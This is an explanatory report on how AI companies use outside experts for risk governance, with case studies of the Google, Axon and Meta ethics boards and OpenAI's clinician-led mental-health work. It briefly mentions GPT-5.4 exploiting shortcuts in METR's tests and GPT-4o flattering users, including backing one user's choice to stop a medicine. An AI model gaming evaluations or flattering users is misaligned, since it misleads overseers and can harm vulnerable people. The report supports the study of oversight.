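# Outside experts in AI companies' risk governance, and how their advice differs from binding safety obligations

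## What outside consultation is and what makes a safety commitment binding

Companies that build artificial intelligence regularly ask people they do not employ to advise on, test or review the risks of their systems, a practice called external expert consultation. For example, psychiatrists comment on how a chatbot answers users in distress, security researchers try to break into it, and a nonprofit or government institute measures what a new model can do before its public release. The practice is also established outside AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists consultation among the activities that run through most general risk-management standards. AI companies mostly choose for themselves whether to consult outside experts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100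 experts, found that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

Whether such consultation protects anyone depends on what the experts do, and on whether anybody can hold the company to what it has promised.

### Forms of consultation

An advisory council, or ethics board, is a standing group of outside experts that advises a company but usually has no power over its decisions. For example, OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI advises the company on mental health.

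In expert probing, specialists test the model directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried their own biological scenarios on a version of the model that refuses no request. They then scored how much its guidance would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice.

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or misbehave, to find its weaknesses before others do. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) looked for security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks online for its user, so that OpenAI could fix them. Red teamers attack particular safeguards, unlike experts who probe a model to judge what it can do.

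In a third-party evaluation, an outside organisation runs its own tests using its own methods. METR, a research nonprofit, did this for GPT-5 when it estimated the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate.

In a methodology review, the company does the testing and outside experts examine its methods and reasoning. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could do with it. Few organisations outside the large laboratories have the computing infrastructure to repeat that work, so reviewers spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results, and recommended changes.

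An embedded assessor works inside the company for weeks or months. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that since October 2026 six METR employees have had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

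An audit checks a company's claims or conduct against a stated standard and ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. In a financial audit, for example, accountants examine a company's private books and sign an opinion for investors who will never see them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want the same for AI developers and concede that auditing in their full sense does not yet exist. They still count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. That review was also a methodology review. The categories overlap because "methodology review" describes what the reviewers did, while "audit" describes what readers may conclude from it.

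The word "evaluation" causes similar confusion. The glossary to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines an evaluation as a single test and an assessment as a broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim. A model can do well on every evaluation and still leave an assessor unpersuaded if the tests were the wrong ones for judging the claim.

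### How a promise comes to bind

A safety commitment is binding when someone other than the company can enforce it. There are several ways to make a commitment binding, and they differ in who can enforce it.

A contract can be enforced by the other party. Contracts are common in this field, but they mostly restrict the experts. The excerpts that OpenAI has published from its agreements with assessors require the assessors to keep non-public information strictly confidential and to get written approval before they publish. No clause in those excerpts obliges OpenAI to act on a finding. Members of the public can rarely sue on such a contract because they are not parties to it.

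A company's charter, its founding legal document, can oblige directors to weigh the public interest or give a separate body a say over safety. Usually only directors and shareholders can enforce the charter, and whoever controls enough votes can amend it.

A company may also sign undertakings with a regulator or an attorney general, often to end an investigation or to get approval for something it wants to do. The office that signed can then go to court to enforce them. Such an agreement covers only what the officials negotiated, and its effect depends on whether they keep monitoring the company.

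A statute binds every company within its scope, whether or not the company agreed to it. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

The last way is indirect. Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims to customers, and securities law forbids materially misleading statements to investors. Neither requires a company to consult anyone, but if a company falsely announces that independent experts review every release, a regulator can punish it. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) points to the US Federal Trade Commission's actions against DoNotPay and Air AI over unsubstantiated claims about their AI products. The weakness of this route is that a company can comply by promising less, for example by saying only that it takes expert advice seriously, which is very hard to prove false.

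Voluntary practices can also gain legal weight over time. BBB National Programs notes that courts and regulators often use voluntary standards to judge whether conduct was reasonable. A company's failure to do what careful companies do by choice may therefore later count against it.

### Accountability and enforceability

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, rates the laboratories' voluntary commitments as failing on accountability because no external body can object, demand justification or impose consequences. These criteria combine accountability, which means having to answer to someone who can object and ask for reasons, with enforceability, which means that someone can compel the company or penalise it.

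A company can consult outside experts without making a binding safety commitment. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public reporting. Within days, Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, complained that the text was vague on accountability, enforcement and timelines, and that it left consultation with civil society to the companies' discretion. More companies joined, and *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) later scored 16 of them. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. On protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores provided only limited accountability, because they drew on public disclosures, so a zero may reflect a lack of disclosure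 rather than neglect, and a bad score carried no penalty.

Similarly, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged more recently, in September 2026, to match Anthropic's plan for evaluators with employee-level access. When OpenAI signed narrower agreements in November, critics such as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, could object but could not compel the company to do more. By contrast, a court would enforce a confidential contract between a company and its assessors, but the public has no standing to ask what it contains.

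### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

1. Who chooses the experts, and who pays them?
2. What may they see?
3. What may they publish?
4. Must the company respond?
5. Who can enforce any of this?

The company usually chooses its outside experts and pays them. OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, some of whom decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report a favorable result, but assessors may still hope to be invited back. Other business between a company and its assessor is a further problem. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will fund embedded evaluation by the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. Financial auditing has had the same problem.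 Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

Outside experts' access to a model ranges from "black-box", where they type inputs and read outputs, to "white-box", where they can examine the model's internals. Access to training records, source code and internal documents is separate. Most evaluators get only black-box access. Experts who review a company's reasoning may have to take its summaries on trust. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that the Anthropic report under review relied substantially on non-public evidence, including an internal survey on model use, and that METR had seen only some of that evidence.

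Publication terms vary even within one company. Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators. Only those in the lowest tier would need approval to publish. Anthropic could require redactions from evaluators in the upper two, and they could dispute the redactions publicly as long as they did not reveal the withheld material.

A duty to respond requires a company to state publicly whether it followed the advice and, if not, why. OpenAI did this voluntarily for gpt-oss, recording which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others, but it had no obligation to do so again.

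Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The comparison fails on enforcement, because a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Larkfield sells a companion chatbot and plans to let it message users first, at any hour. Larkfield has a council of seven clinicians, whom it picked and pays. They see the product plan and a summary of a short trial, but not the trial data. All seven advise Larkfield to wait until it has completed a three-month trial with socially isolated users. Larkfield wants to launch now.

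Larkfield has no duty to respond to the advice, so it launches. The advice is confidential, so the public never learns of it, and Larkfield can truthfully say that it consulted leading clinicians. The members can resign, but explaining why may breach their confidentiality agreements, which are the only part of the arrangement that a court would enforce.

If a statute also required Larkfield to publish the advice and a reasoned reply within thirty days, the company could still launch on the same day. But it would have to give a public reason, such as that the short trial found no rise in distress, and the clinicians could answer that the trial included hardly any isolated users. If someone came to harm, a regulator or a family's lawyer would have a dated record of what Larkfield knew. If the published reason was false, the law on deceptive statements might also apply. Some companies in this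 position would run the longer trial, while others would stop asking the council questions that could lead to advice they didn't want to publish.

An approval right is a power to stop or delay a decision until conditions are met. If the council has one, Larkfield must run the trial before launching the feature. It loses three months, perhaps to a competitor, and if the feature turns out to be harmless, users have gone without something they wanted. Larkfield also has a much stronger motive to appoint agreeable clinicians, so who chooses them matters more than it did when they could only advise. The right also needs protection from Larkfield itself, which can abolish a council that exists only by its own decision, as Google did with an ethics council in 2019. If the right is part of an agreement with a regulator, Larkfield has to persuade the regulator first.

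### How consultation could reduce risk

Most obviously, outsiders can reduce risk by finding faults the company did not know about. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found safety problems that developers then fixed. These findings do not show how much risk the tests removed, because the company's own staff might have caught the same faults a week later. A more useful figure would be the number of serious faults that only the outsiders found. A test that finds no faults is even weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues warn that failing to identify risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the testers had little access or time.

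Consultation may also correct the company's judgement about facts it already has. Cohesive teams talk themselves out of doubts, and staff under a launch deadline feel pressure to sign off. Measuring this effect requires knowing what the company would have decided alone, which hardly anyone writes down beforehand. The gpt-oss reviewers did change OpenAI's procedure for retraining the model, but that doesn't show whether they affected the decision to release it.

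Finally, outside experts can make a bad decision riskier for a company even when they tell it nothing new, because an expert might resign publicly or a damaging document might end up in court. Brundage and colleagues suggest that expecting independent review may lead developers to invest in safeguards earlier. This is plausible but hard to measure, because success would mean a launch that didn't happen. A fair test would compare similar companies, or the same company at different times, with and without outside scrutiny, but such comparisons are scarce. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on whether AI risk management works in practice as limited, which they attribute to a lack of incident reporting and monitoring.

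### The case for voluntary consultation and the case for duties

The best argument for leaving consultation voluntary is that the methods are still unsettled. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then lowered the estimate to about 6 after human review showed that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. A law requiring the first procedure would have locked in a bad measurement. Companies and evaluators can change a procedure in weeks, and they can try arrangements that no official would have thought to require. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, without formal arrangements or commitments on access. METR staff now have desks at Anthropic.

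A company will more readily show a half-finished risk analysis to a trusted critic than to someone whose notes may support a fine. Few people can do this work, and governments struggle to hire and keep them. A legal duty on every developer could therefore leave these experts with too little time for each company, or hand the work to people who only check that formal requirements are met.

The argument for binding duties is that voluntary arrangements are weakest when they are most needed. When outside advice would delay a major product, the people who set up the consultation have the strongest reason to narrow it and the power to do so. A company can also change its mind about a voluntary commitment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that when Anthropic revised its safety framework in May 2025, in ways that outside observers called a weakening, no external body could demand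 a justification. A legal duty would have stayed in force until legislators changed it.

Legal duties also apply to companies that would never volunteer for review. If only careful developers submit to review, they pay for it while less careful rivals make similar claims at less expense. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale only after a sulfanilamide preparation killed more than 100 people in 1937. Its manufacturer could have consulted a toxicologist voluntarily. Legal duties can also fail when the company does the checking. Brundage and colleagues attribute the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft subject to mandatory certification, to excessive self-certification and deference to the manufacturer.

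## Ethics boards at Google, Axon and Meta

Three technology companies that set up ethics boards between 2018 and 2020 gave them very different amounts of power. Google asked its council to discuss ethical questions. Axon, which sells Taser stun weapons and body cameras to police forces, promised to consult its board before launching anything ethically risky, but kept the final decision. Meta agreed to follow its Oversight Board's decisions, but only on individual posts.

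### Google's council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, or ATEAC, on 26 March 2019, nine months after publishing its AI principles. It wanted advice on hard cases under those principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the eight members would meet four times that year, and the company planned to publish a report on their discussions. Google did not promise to follow or respond to their advice.

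The dispute was over who sat on the council. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned on 30 March, saying it was the wrong forum for him to do this work, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board*. Two days later, Google employees published an open letter against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They objected to her views on transgender people and immigrants, and argued that Google was putting closeness to power ahead of those people's wellbeing. The copy in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) has 2,476 signatories. The appointment of a third member, Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, revived an old dispute among staff about military uses of AI, according to the Vox report extracted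 in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*.

On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google ended the council. Google said in a note at the top of the original post that the council could not work as the company wanted "in the current environment". It offered no view on the objections to James or Gibbens.

The council failed partly because Google had appointed the members itself. Critics had nobody else to complain to, and Google could settle the dispute only by dropping a member or closing the council. Dropping James would presumably have started a second dispute, with conservatives. Google's own staff, who had no formal role in the council, applied the pressure that worked. It is unclear whether Google would have listened to the council's advice, because the council closed before publishing any.

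### Axon's board and face recognition

Axon's board lasted four years and left a much better record. Its *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the board's job as guiding the company on new AI-powered policing products, without any power to approve them. Axon picked the first members. Existing members suggested later ones, and the board ratified them. Each member could take up to $15,000 a year, made up of a flat $5,000 and $5,000 for each of two annual meetings, though some took nothing or gave the money away. The Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University's law school, drafted agendas and did research for the board. Axon gave it $20,000 towards the cost, and its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

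Axon committed in its operating principles to discuss ethically risky products with the board before launching them. The members signed non-disclosure agreements that barred them from discussing a product in development, even if Axon later dropped it. They could talk freely about a product once Axon had made it public. The members said Axon gave them all the information they asked for.

In April 2018 a coalition of civil rights groups, including the ACLU and the NAACP, told Axon's new ethics board in a letter that live face recognition on body cameras was unethical whatever the safeguards, and that an ethics process would have no legitimacy unless it put people from the most heavily policed communities at its centre. Axon had invited people from the civil liberties and racial justice movements to join the board, but most declined, some partly because of the non-disclosure agreements.

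Face recognition was the board's first big subject. The members distinguished face detection from face matching, which people often confuse. Face detection finds faces in a picture, and Axon was using it in software that blurs people out of footage before its release. The board supported that use. Face matching compares a face with a database to identify the person. In June 2019 the board concluded that face matching was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras, because it made more errors with women than with men and more with people of colour than with white people. It asked Axon to commit publicly to not developing face-matching products.

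Axon agreed on the day the report came out. Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019) described this as an agreement to keep face recognition off Axon's products. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, used narrower wording. Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech* quotes him as saying that Axon would not commercialise face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

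This was the board's best-known success, but the board was asking Axon to give up something it did not yet have and could not yet have sold in its most ambitious form. Axon had told the members that none of its staff were working on face matching for a product, and camera batteries could not have powered continuous face scanning through a whole shift.

 Axon's promise was public all the same, and it held for more than six years, three of them after the board had gone.

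In December 2025 Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on body cameras. The trial involves about 50 officers and watch lists of roughly 7,000 people, according to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado (2025). Smith calls it "early-stage field research" and says it is not a product launch, so on a strict reading it doesn't break his 2019 promise. He says the technology has become much more accurate, but Axon concedes that distance, lighting and camera angle can hurt accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Equal performance across races was one of the board's conditions. Friedman, who can now only make requests through the press, wants Axon to publish its evaluations.

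Unlike Axon, the Edmonton police had a legal duty to do a privacy impact assessment, which Alberta requires for projects that collect highly sensitive personal data. The force sent its assessment to the province's privacy commissioner on the day it announced the trial. Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial* reports that the force had not obtained approval.

### The vote on Taser drones

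In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, its plan for a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. The board spent more than a year on the idea, according to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023). The members concentrated on the use they found most persuasive, which was against an armed person. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so officers in that situation often resort to a gun, and a Taser on a drone might save the person's life.

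The board designed a trial with the strongest safeguards it could devise, then asked whether even that trial should go ahead. A human would make every decision to fire, and only after a supervisor had unlocked the weapon. Local legislators would have to authorise the drone. Axon would be able to disable the drones of any force that misused them.

Axon also paid for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce police violence. The results were mixed. In one study, Chicago officers used force 10% more often after getting Tasers and didn't use guns any less, although the number of incidents fell after Axon changed its training materials.

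In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial, even assuming that Axon would adopt every safeguard. All twelve took the possible benefit seriously, since American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The four in the minority thought the safeguards were good enough to justify a trial in a few cities, but the majority did not believe they would work in practice. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in quality, officers almost never pay damages themselves, and many officers dismissed by one force find work at another. A successful trial in a well-run department would not have resolved this objection, because Axon might then have sold the drone to badly run ones.

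On 24 May a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, before the board had explained its vote to Axon, the company announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places. Remote operators would fly them using live camera feeds. The board had never evaluated this use, and it had warned Axon for years against constant live surveillance. Its members also doubted the drones would work. Mass shooters often wear body armour, and a drone cannot open a door, though Axon later suggested cutting openings in the doors.

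Axon told the board members shortly before it announced its plan publicly. Friedman recalls in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he "begged" Smith to consult the board first, as the operating principles required, but Smith went ahead with the announcement.

### What made Axon pause

Nine members resigned and signed Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), dated 6 June. They included Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI and later lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Friedman and colleagues put the board's size at twelve, which fits the eight-to-four vote, but Policing Project's press release of the same day, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), puts it at thirteen.

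Axon paused the project before the statement was published. On Sunday 5 June, one of the nine, Wael Abd-Almageed, told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were leaving. Later that day, Smith announced that Axon was pausing work "in light of feedback", according to the Reuters report in Al Arabiya's *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022).

The advice alone did not stop Axon. The board had formally voted against a much milder version of the plan, and its members then pleaded privately with the company, but Axon announced the drones anyway. Friedman and colleagues write that it kept promoting them in the media over the following days, and they attribute the pause to the resignations. The timing supports them, but they are hardly neutral, and the resignations were not the only pressure on Axon that weekend. EFF (2022), a digital rights group that employed one of the nine, thanked people who had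 protested on social media as well as the board. A critic quoted by Gizmodo credited both the public outcry and the resignations. In PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (2022), Smith said he had meant to start a conversation and had learned from it how complex the issues were.

One case is not enough to separate these causes. Publicity probably stopped the project, with the resignations generating much of it. The board's advice probably mattered too, but indirectly. Because the board had a recorded vote and a written promise of consultation, its members could point to exactly what Axon had disregarded, which made their resignations harder to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

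Resignation is the only sanction that an advisory board always has, and each member can use it only once. The nine had stayed when Axon rejected their advice before, which was reasonable because they had also had successes. For example, Axon had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media after they objected. If they had resigned at the first refusal, they would have lost their chance to influence anything else. When they did resign, they gave up what they called an "unparalleled view" of what police suppliers were planning.

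Resignation as a sanction also depends on members being able to explain why they left. The clinicians in the Larkfield example could not safely do so, but Axon's board members could, because their non-disclosure agreements did not cover what the company had already announced. It also helped that they had other careers and that Axon paid them little.

The board disbanded soon afterwards, and Axon set up a replacement, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, to comment on a limited number of products. The pause was temporary, and by January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers, officials and the public to win acceptance for armed drones, Friedman and colleagues report. Axon later bought a company that makes military drones, according to The Markup.

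### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board the final say on some decisions, a power Axon's board never had. The Oversight Board rules on whether individual disputed posts should stay up, and Meta has agreed to carry out those rulings. In one recent case, Meta removed an anti-scam video posted by the Taiwanese authorities, then reversed its decision after the board overruled it. A founding member of the board gives this example in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026).

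Meta puts money into a trust, which funds a separate company that runs the board and contracts with its members. Because Meta commits the money several years ahead, it cannot easily punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the board's budget. But it remains the only contributor and could decline to renew the funding. The founding member calls this a vulnerability but maintains that it has not compromised the board's independence. That may well be right, but a board member is not an impartial judge of the question. Meta chose many of the first members, and the board now does its own recruiting.

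The rulings' legal force is less clear than the word "binding" implies. A company that breaks a contract often owes only compensation, and it is hard to see how the board would lose money if Meta refused to restore a video. Meta probably complies mainly because defying a body it created, and whose authority it has advertised, would be embarrassing, while restoring one post requires almost no sacrifice.

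The board also recommends changes to Meta's policies. These recommendations are not binding, but the board's governing rules require Meta to answer each one publicly, normally within 60 days, which is more than Axon or Google promised. A committee of the board then tracks what Meta does and publishes an assessment, so the body that made the recommendations also judges how well Meta has followed them. To assess changes inside Meta's enforcement systems, the board presumably has to rely in part on what Meta tells it. An overall implementation rate can also mislead, because it can count a clearer sentence in the rulebook and an expensive change to moderation as one recommendation each.

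In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful conduct. The board had no vote because these were policy decisions rather than cases. That April, the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure, and made recommendations that Meta was free to decline. The founding member also publicly denounced the retreat from moderation. Meta can therefore obey every ruling the board makes and still change the rules that the board applies.

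### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, sorts the decisions a company faces into five groups: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. The three boards compare as follows.

| Choice | Google | Axon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Discuss hard cases under Google's AI principles | Advise on policing products before launch | Decide content cases and recommend policy |
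| Legal structure | Panel convened by Google | Panel with written operating principles and non-disclosure agreements | Separate company, funded through a trust |
| Membership | Eight, all Google's choice | Eleven in 2019; Axon chose the first | 21; Meta chose many of the first, and the board now recruits |
| Decision rules | No stated procedure | Votes, advisory only | Binding on cases, advisory on policy |
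| Resources | Four planned meetings | Modest pay and university staff | A trust with Meta as sole contributor |

Google's council failed because of its membership before its other design choices could be tested. Axon's board is a better test because several of its design choices were sound. It had research staff, early access to products and more than a year to consider the drone. One member also took ethical concerns from Axon employees, a function that Schuett and colleagues recommend considering. None of this helped once the chief executive had decided to go ahead, because the decision rules left all decisions to the company.

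A different reporting line might have helped. Schuett and colleagues argue that an ethics board can reduce risk more easily if it has a direct channel to the company's board of directors, who can overrule or replace senior executives. Axon's experts dealt mainly with Smith and his staff, when they needed someone who could overrule him. A rule that sent an adverse vote straight to the directors would at least have put the question to people who had not already announced the product, though they might still have backed him.

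Schuett and colleagues are unsure how much an ethics board adds at a company that already assesses its risks carefully. They also worry that other teams may work less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch their mistakes. The histories of these three boards don't show whether that worry is justified. The boards also differed in nearly everything, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one choice.

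These cases suggest a trade-off between power and scope. Axon let its board discuss whether a weapon should exist but kept the decision for itself. Meta let its board make decisions, but only about individual pieces of content, which the company could restore or remove at little expense. None of the three companies gave outsiders a binding say over a product launch.

### Applying the model to AI products

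The founding member writing in Just Security wants AI companies to copy the Oversight Board and improve on it. Each company would have an external body with binding authority, which would choose its own members from open nominations. An industry-wide fund would pay for these bodies so that none depended on a single company. They would also have to anticipate risks, because acting only after harm has occurred would be too slow for AI. The essay contrasts this model with OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose decisions are not public.

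The proposals on funding and appointments address real weaknesses in Meta's arrangement. So does the suggestion that the Oversight Board present its annual report to Meta's directors and make it available to shareholders, which would create something like the channel that Axon's board lacked. As evidence that investors value such structures, the essay cites a study of 52 listed American companies, which found that those with formal accountability for societal risks had less volatile share prices. This is weak support, because large, stable companies may be more likely to set up such structures.

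A harder problem is deciding what the binding rulings would cover. The Oversight Board works because it rules on individual posts, which Meta can restore the next day. A conversation with a chatbot is usually over by the time anyone could appeal. An outside board might rule that the chatbot had answered a distressed user badly, but the useful remedy would be to change how the model answers everyone. Under Meta's rules, that would be a policy recommendation, which the company could refuse. A board like Meta's could, with little change, handle AI company decisions that resemble Meta's cases, such as closing a user's account or denying a researcher access to a restricted model.

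People worry most about decisions to launch a model or add a risky feature. For those decisions, the founding member's proposal would require a company to let outsiders delay its products, and a company that agreed would give up far more than Meta did. Without that power, even a well-funded and independently chosen board would be like Axon's in May 2022, which had a careful majority opinion but no way to make the company wait for it.

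## OpenAI's mental health experts and the adult mode they opposed

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. One Reddit user reported that the chatbot had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' instant ratings, such as the thumbs-up button, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

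People like being agreed with, even when they are losing touch with reality, so their approval is a poor guide to whether an answer is safe. Clinicians can judge that better. OpenAI consulted many of them during 2025 and reported that its model's answers to distressed users had improved greatly. That October it also announced a council of experts on wellbeing. Three months later, the council unanimously opposed adult mode, which OpenAI had already decided to pursue.

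### What the clinicians did

The clinicians belong to OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 of them worked on this project. Each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal answers to prompts about mental health, analysing the model's answers, rating the safety of answers from different models, or giving general guidance. Some may never have rated an answer.

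OpenAI first mapped the kinds of harm a conversation could cause. It looked for them in real conversations, tests and user research, then asked outside experts to review its definitions and policies. Next it retrained the model and changed the product, measured the results and made adjustments.

The definitions are in guides that OpenAI built and the clinicians checked. OpenAI calls these guides taxonomies, and they describe the features of a sensitive conversation and what good and bad answers look like. They cover psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. The guide on emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs that someone is becoming attached to the model at the expense of other people or their obligations.

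One published example involves a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. The updated ChatGPT acknowledges the fear, tells the user plainly that no aircraft can do this, offers a breathing exercise and suggests talking to a professional or someone they trust. Clinicians wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health. OpenAI does not explain exactly how it used them, but developers usually train a model on such answers or grade its output against them.

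Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 answers, some from the updated GPT-5 and some from earlier models. OpenAI does not say whether the raters knew which model wrote each answer. This matters because the models have recognisably different styles, and a rater who expects the newer model to be better may give it higher ratings.

The clinicians agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, so the verdict on roughly one answer in four depended on which clinician gave it. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance. If raters approved of half the answers, 74% agreement would give a kappa of (0.74 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.48, about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.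 If they approved of 80%, chance agreement would rise to 68% and kappa would fall to 0.19. OpenAI does not publish the approval rate, and it calls the reliability "fair".

### The results by category

OpenAI measured the improvement in three ways.

| Area | Fall in bad answers in real use, as OpenAI estimated it | Fall in bad answers, as clinicians rated them | Good answers on the hard test set |
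|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 39% (677 answers) | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% (630 answers) | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 answers) | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI estimated that bad answers fell by 65% to 80% in real use. The experts measured a smaller fall, of 39% to 52%, but OpenAI's summary mentions the 170 experts in the same sentence as the larger range, so readers could easily assume that the experts measured it. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because the clinicians judged especially difficult conversations and compared the update with GPT-4o, while OpenAI's estimate compared it with the GPT-5 of August 2025.

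A percentage reduction also does not show how many bad answers remain. A 39% drop could mean a fall from 10 bad answers per 100 to about 6, or from 80 to about 49. OpenAI did not publish the rates behind the clinicians' figures.

It did publish them for the hard test set, which has more than 1,000 conversations in each area. Language models grade the answers. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its tests around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. This design makes sense because a test that every model passes cannot show progress.

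### Psychosis and mania in numbers

On the psychosis and mania test, the score rose from 0.273 to 0.926, which means bad answers fell by 90%, from 727 to 74 per 1,000 test conversations. OpenAI estimated that they fell by 65% in real use.

The choice of cases probably explains some of the difference. Suppose a model responds badly in 500 of 10,000 conversations, and its developer turns those 500 into a test. The model's original answers would score zero, but because a chatbot's answers vary between attempts, the same unchanged model might get 150 right on a second try and score 30%. Almost any later attempt at such a test would look like progress. This effect inflates the figure, though it is unlikely to account for a rise of 65 points, and the clinicians saw improvement too. OpenAI also used the same guides to train and grade the model, so a mistake in the guides would not lower the score.

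A fall in bad answers may not reduce harm by the same proportion. Suppose the August model answered badly in 1,000 of 10,000 real conversations with people showing signs of psychosis or mania, and 20 of those bad answers contributed to something serious, such as a person abandoning treatment. A 65% fall would leave 350 bad answers. If the update removed dangerous and trivial mistakes at the same rate, 7 of the 20 serious cases would remain. If most of the serious harm came from hours-long conversations and the update mainly improved short ones, nearly all 20 could remain. If the update worked best on the most serious cases, only one or two might remain.

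OpenAI's 65% figure is consistent with all of these outcomes, because the company measured its models' answers and published nothing about what happened to the users. It tested long conversations separately and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in them. That is reassuring about long conversations in general, but the results it charted were for people asking for instructions on suicide or self-harm, which is a different problem from a model slowly coming to agree with a user's delusion.

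The estimate for real use also covers only conversations that OpenAI's systems can detect. The company estimates that about 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the 500 million weekly users it claimed in April 2025, that would be 350,000 people a week. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate detector flags many people who are well, and making it stricter means missing more who are ill. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially. If the update helped least in the conversations that the detector missed, the true reduction was smaller than 65%.

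### Checks from outside

Nobody outside OpenAI could reproduce the 65% figure, because it depends on private conversations. Privacy is a good reason not to publish them, but an auditor could have examined the detector and the sampling under a confidentiality agreement.

OpenAI could have shared the hard test set more easily, but it described the evaluations it had developed with the clinicians as tools for internal use. It had, however, released HealthBench, its general health test. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians helped to build that test, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 grading criteria. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) could therefore extract and check a mental health subset and use models from several companies as graders.

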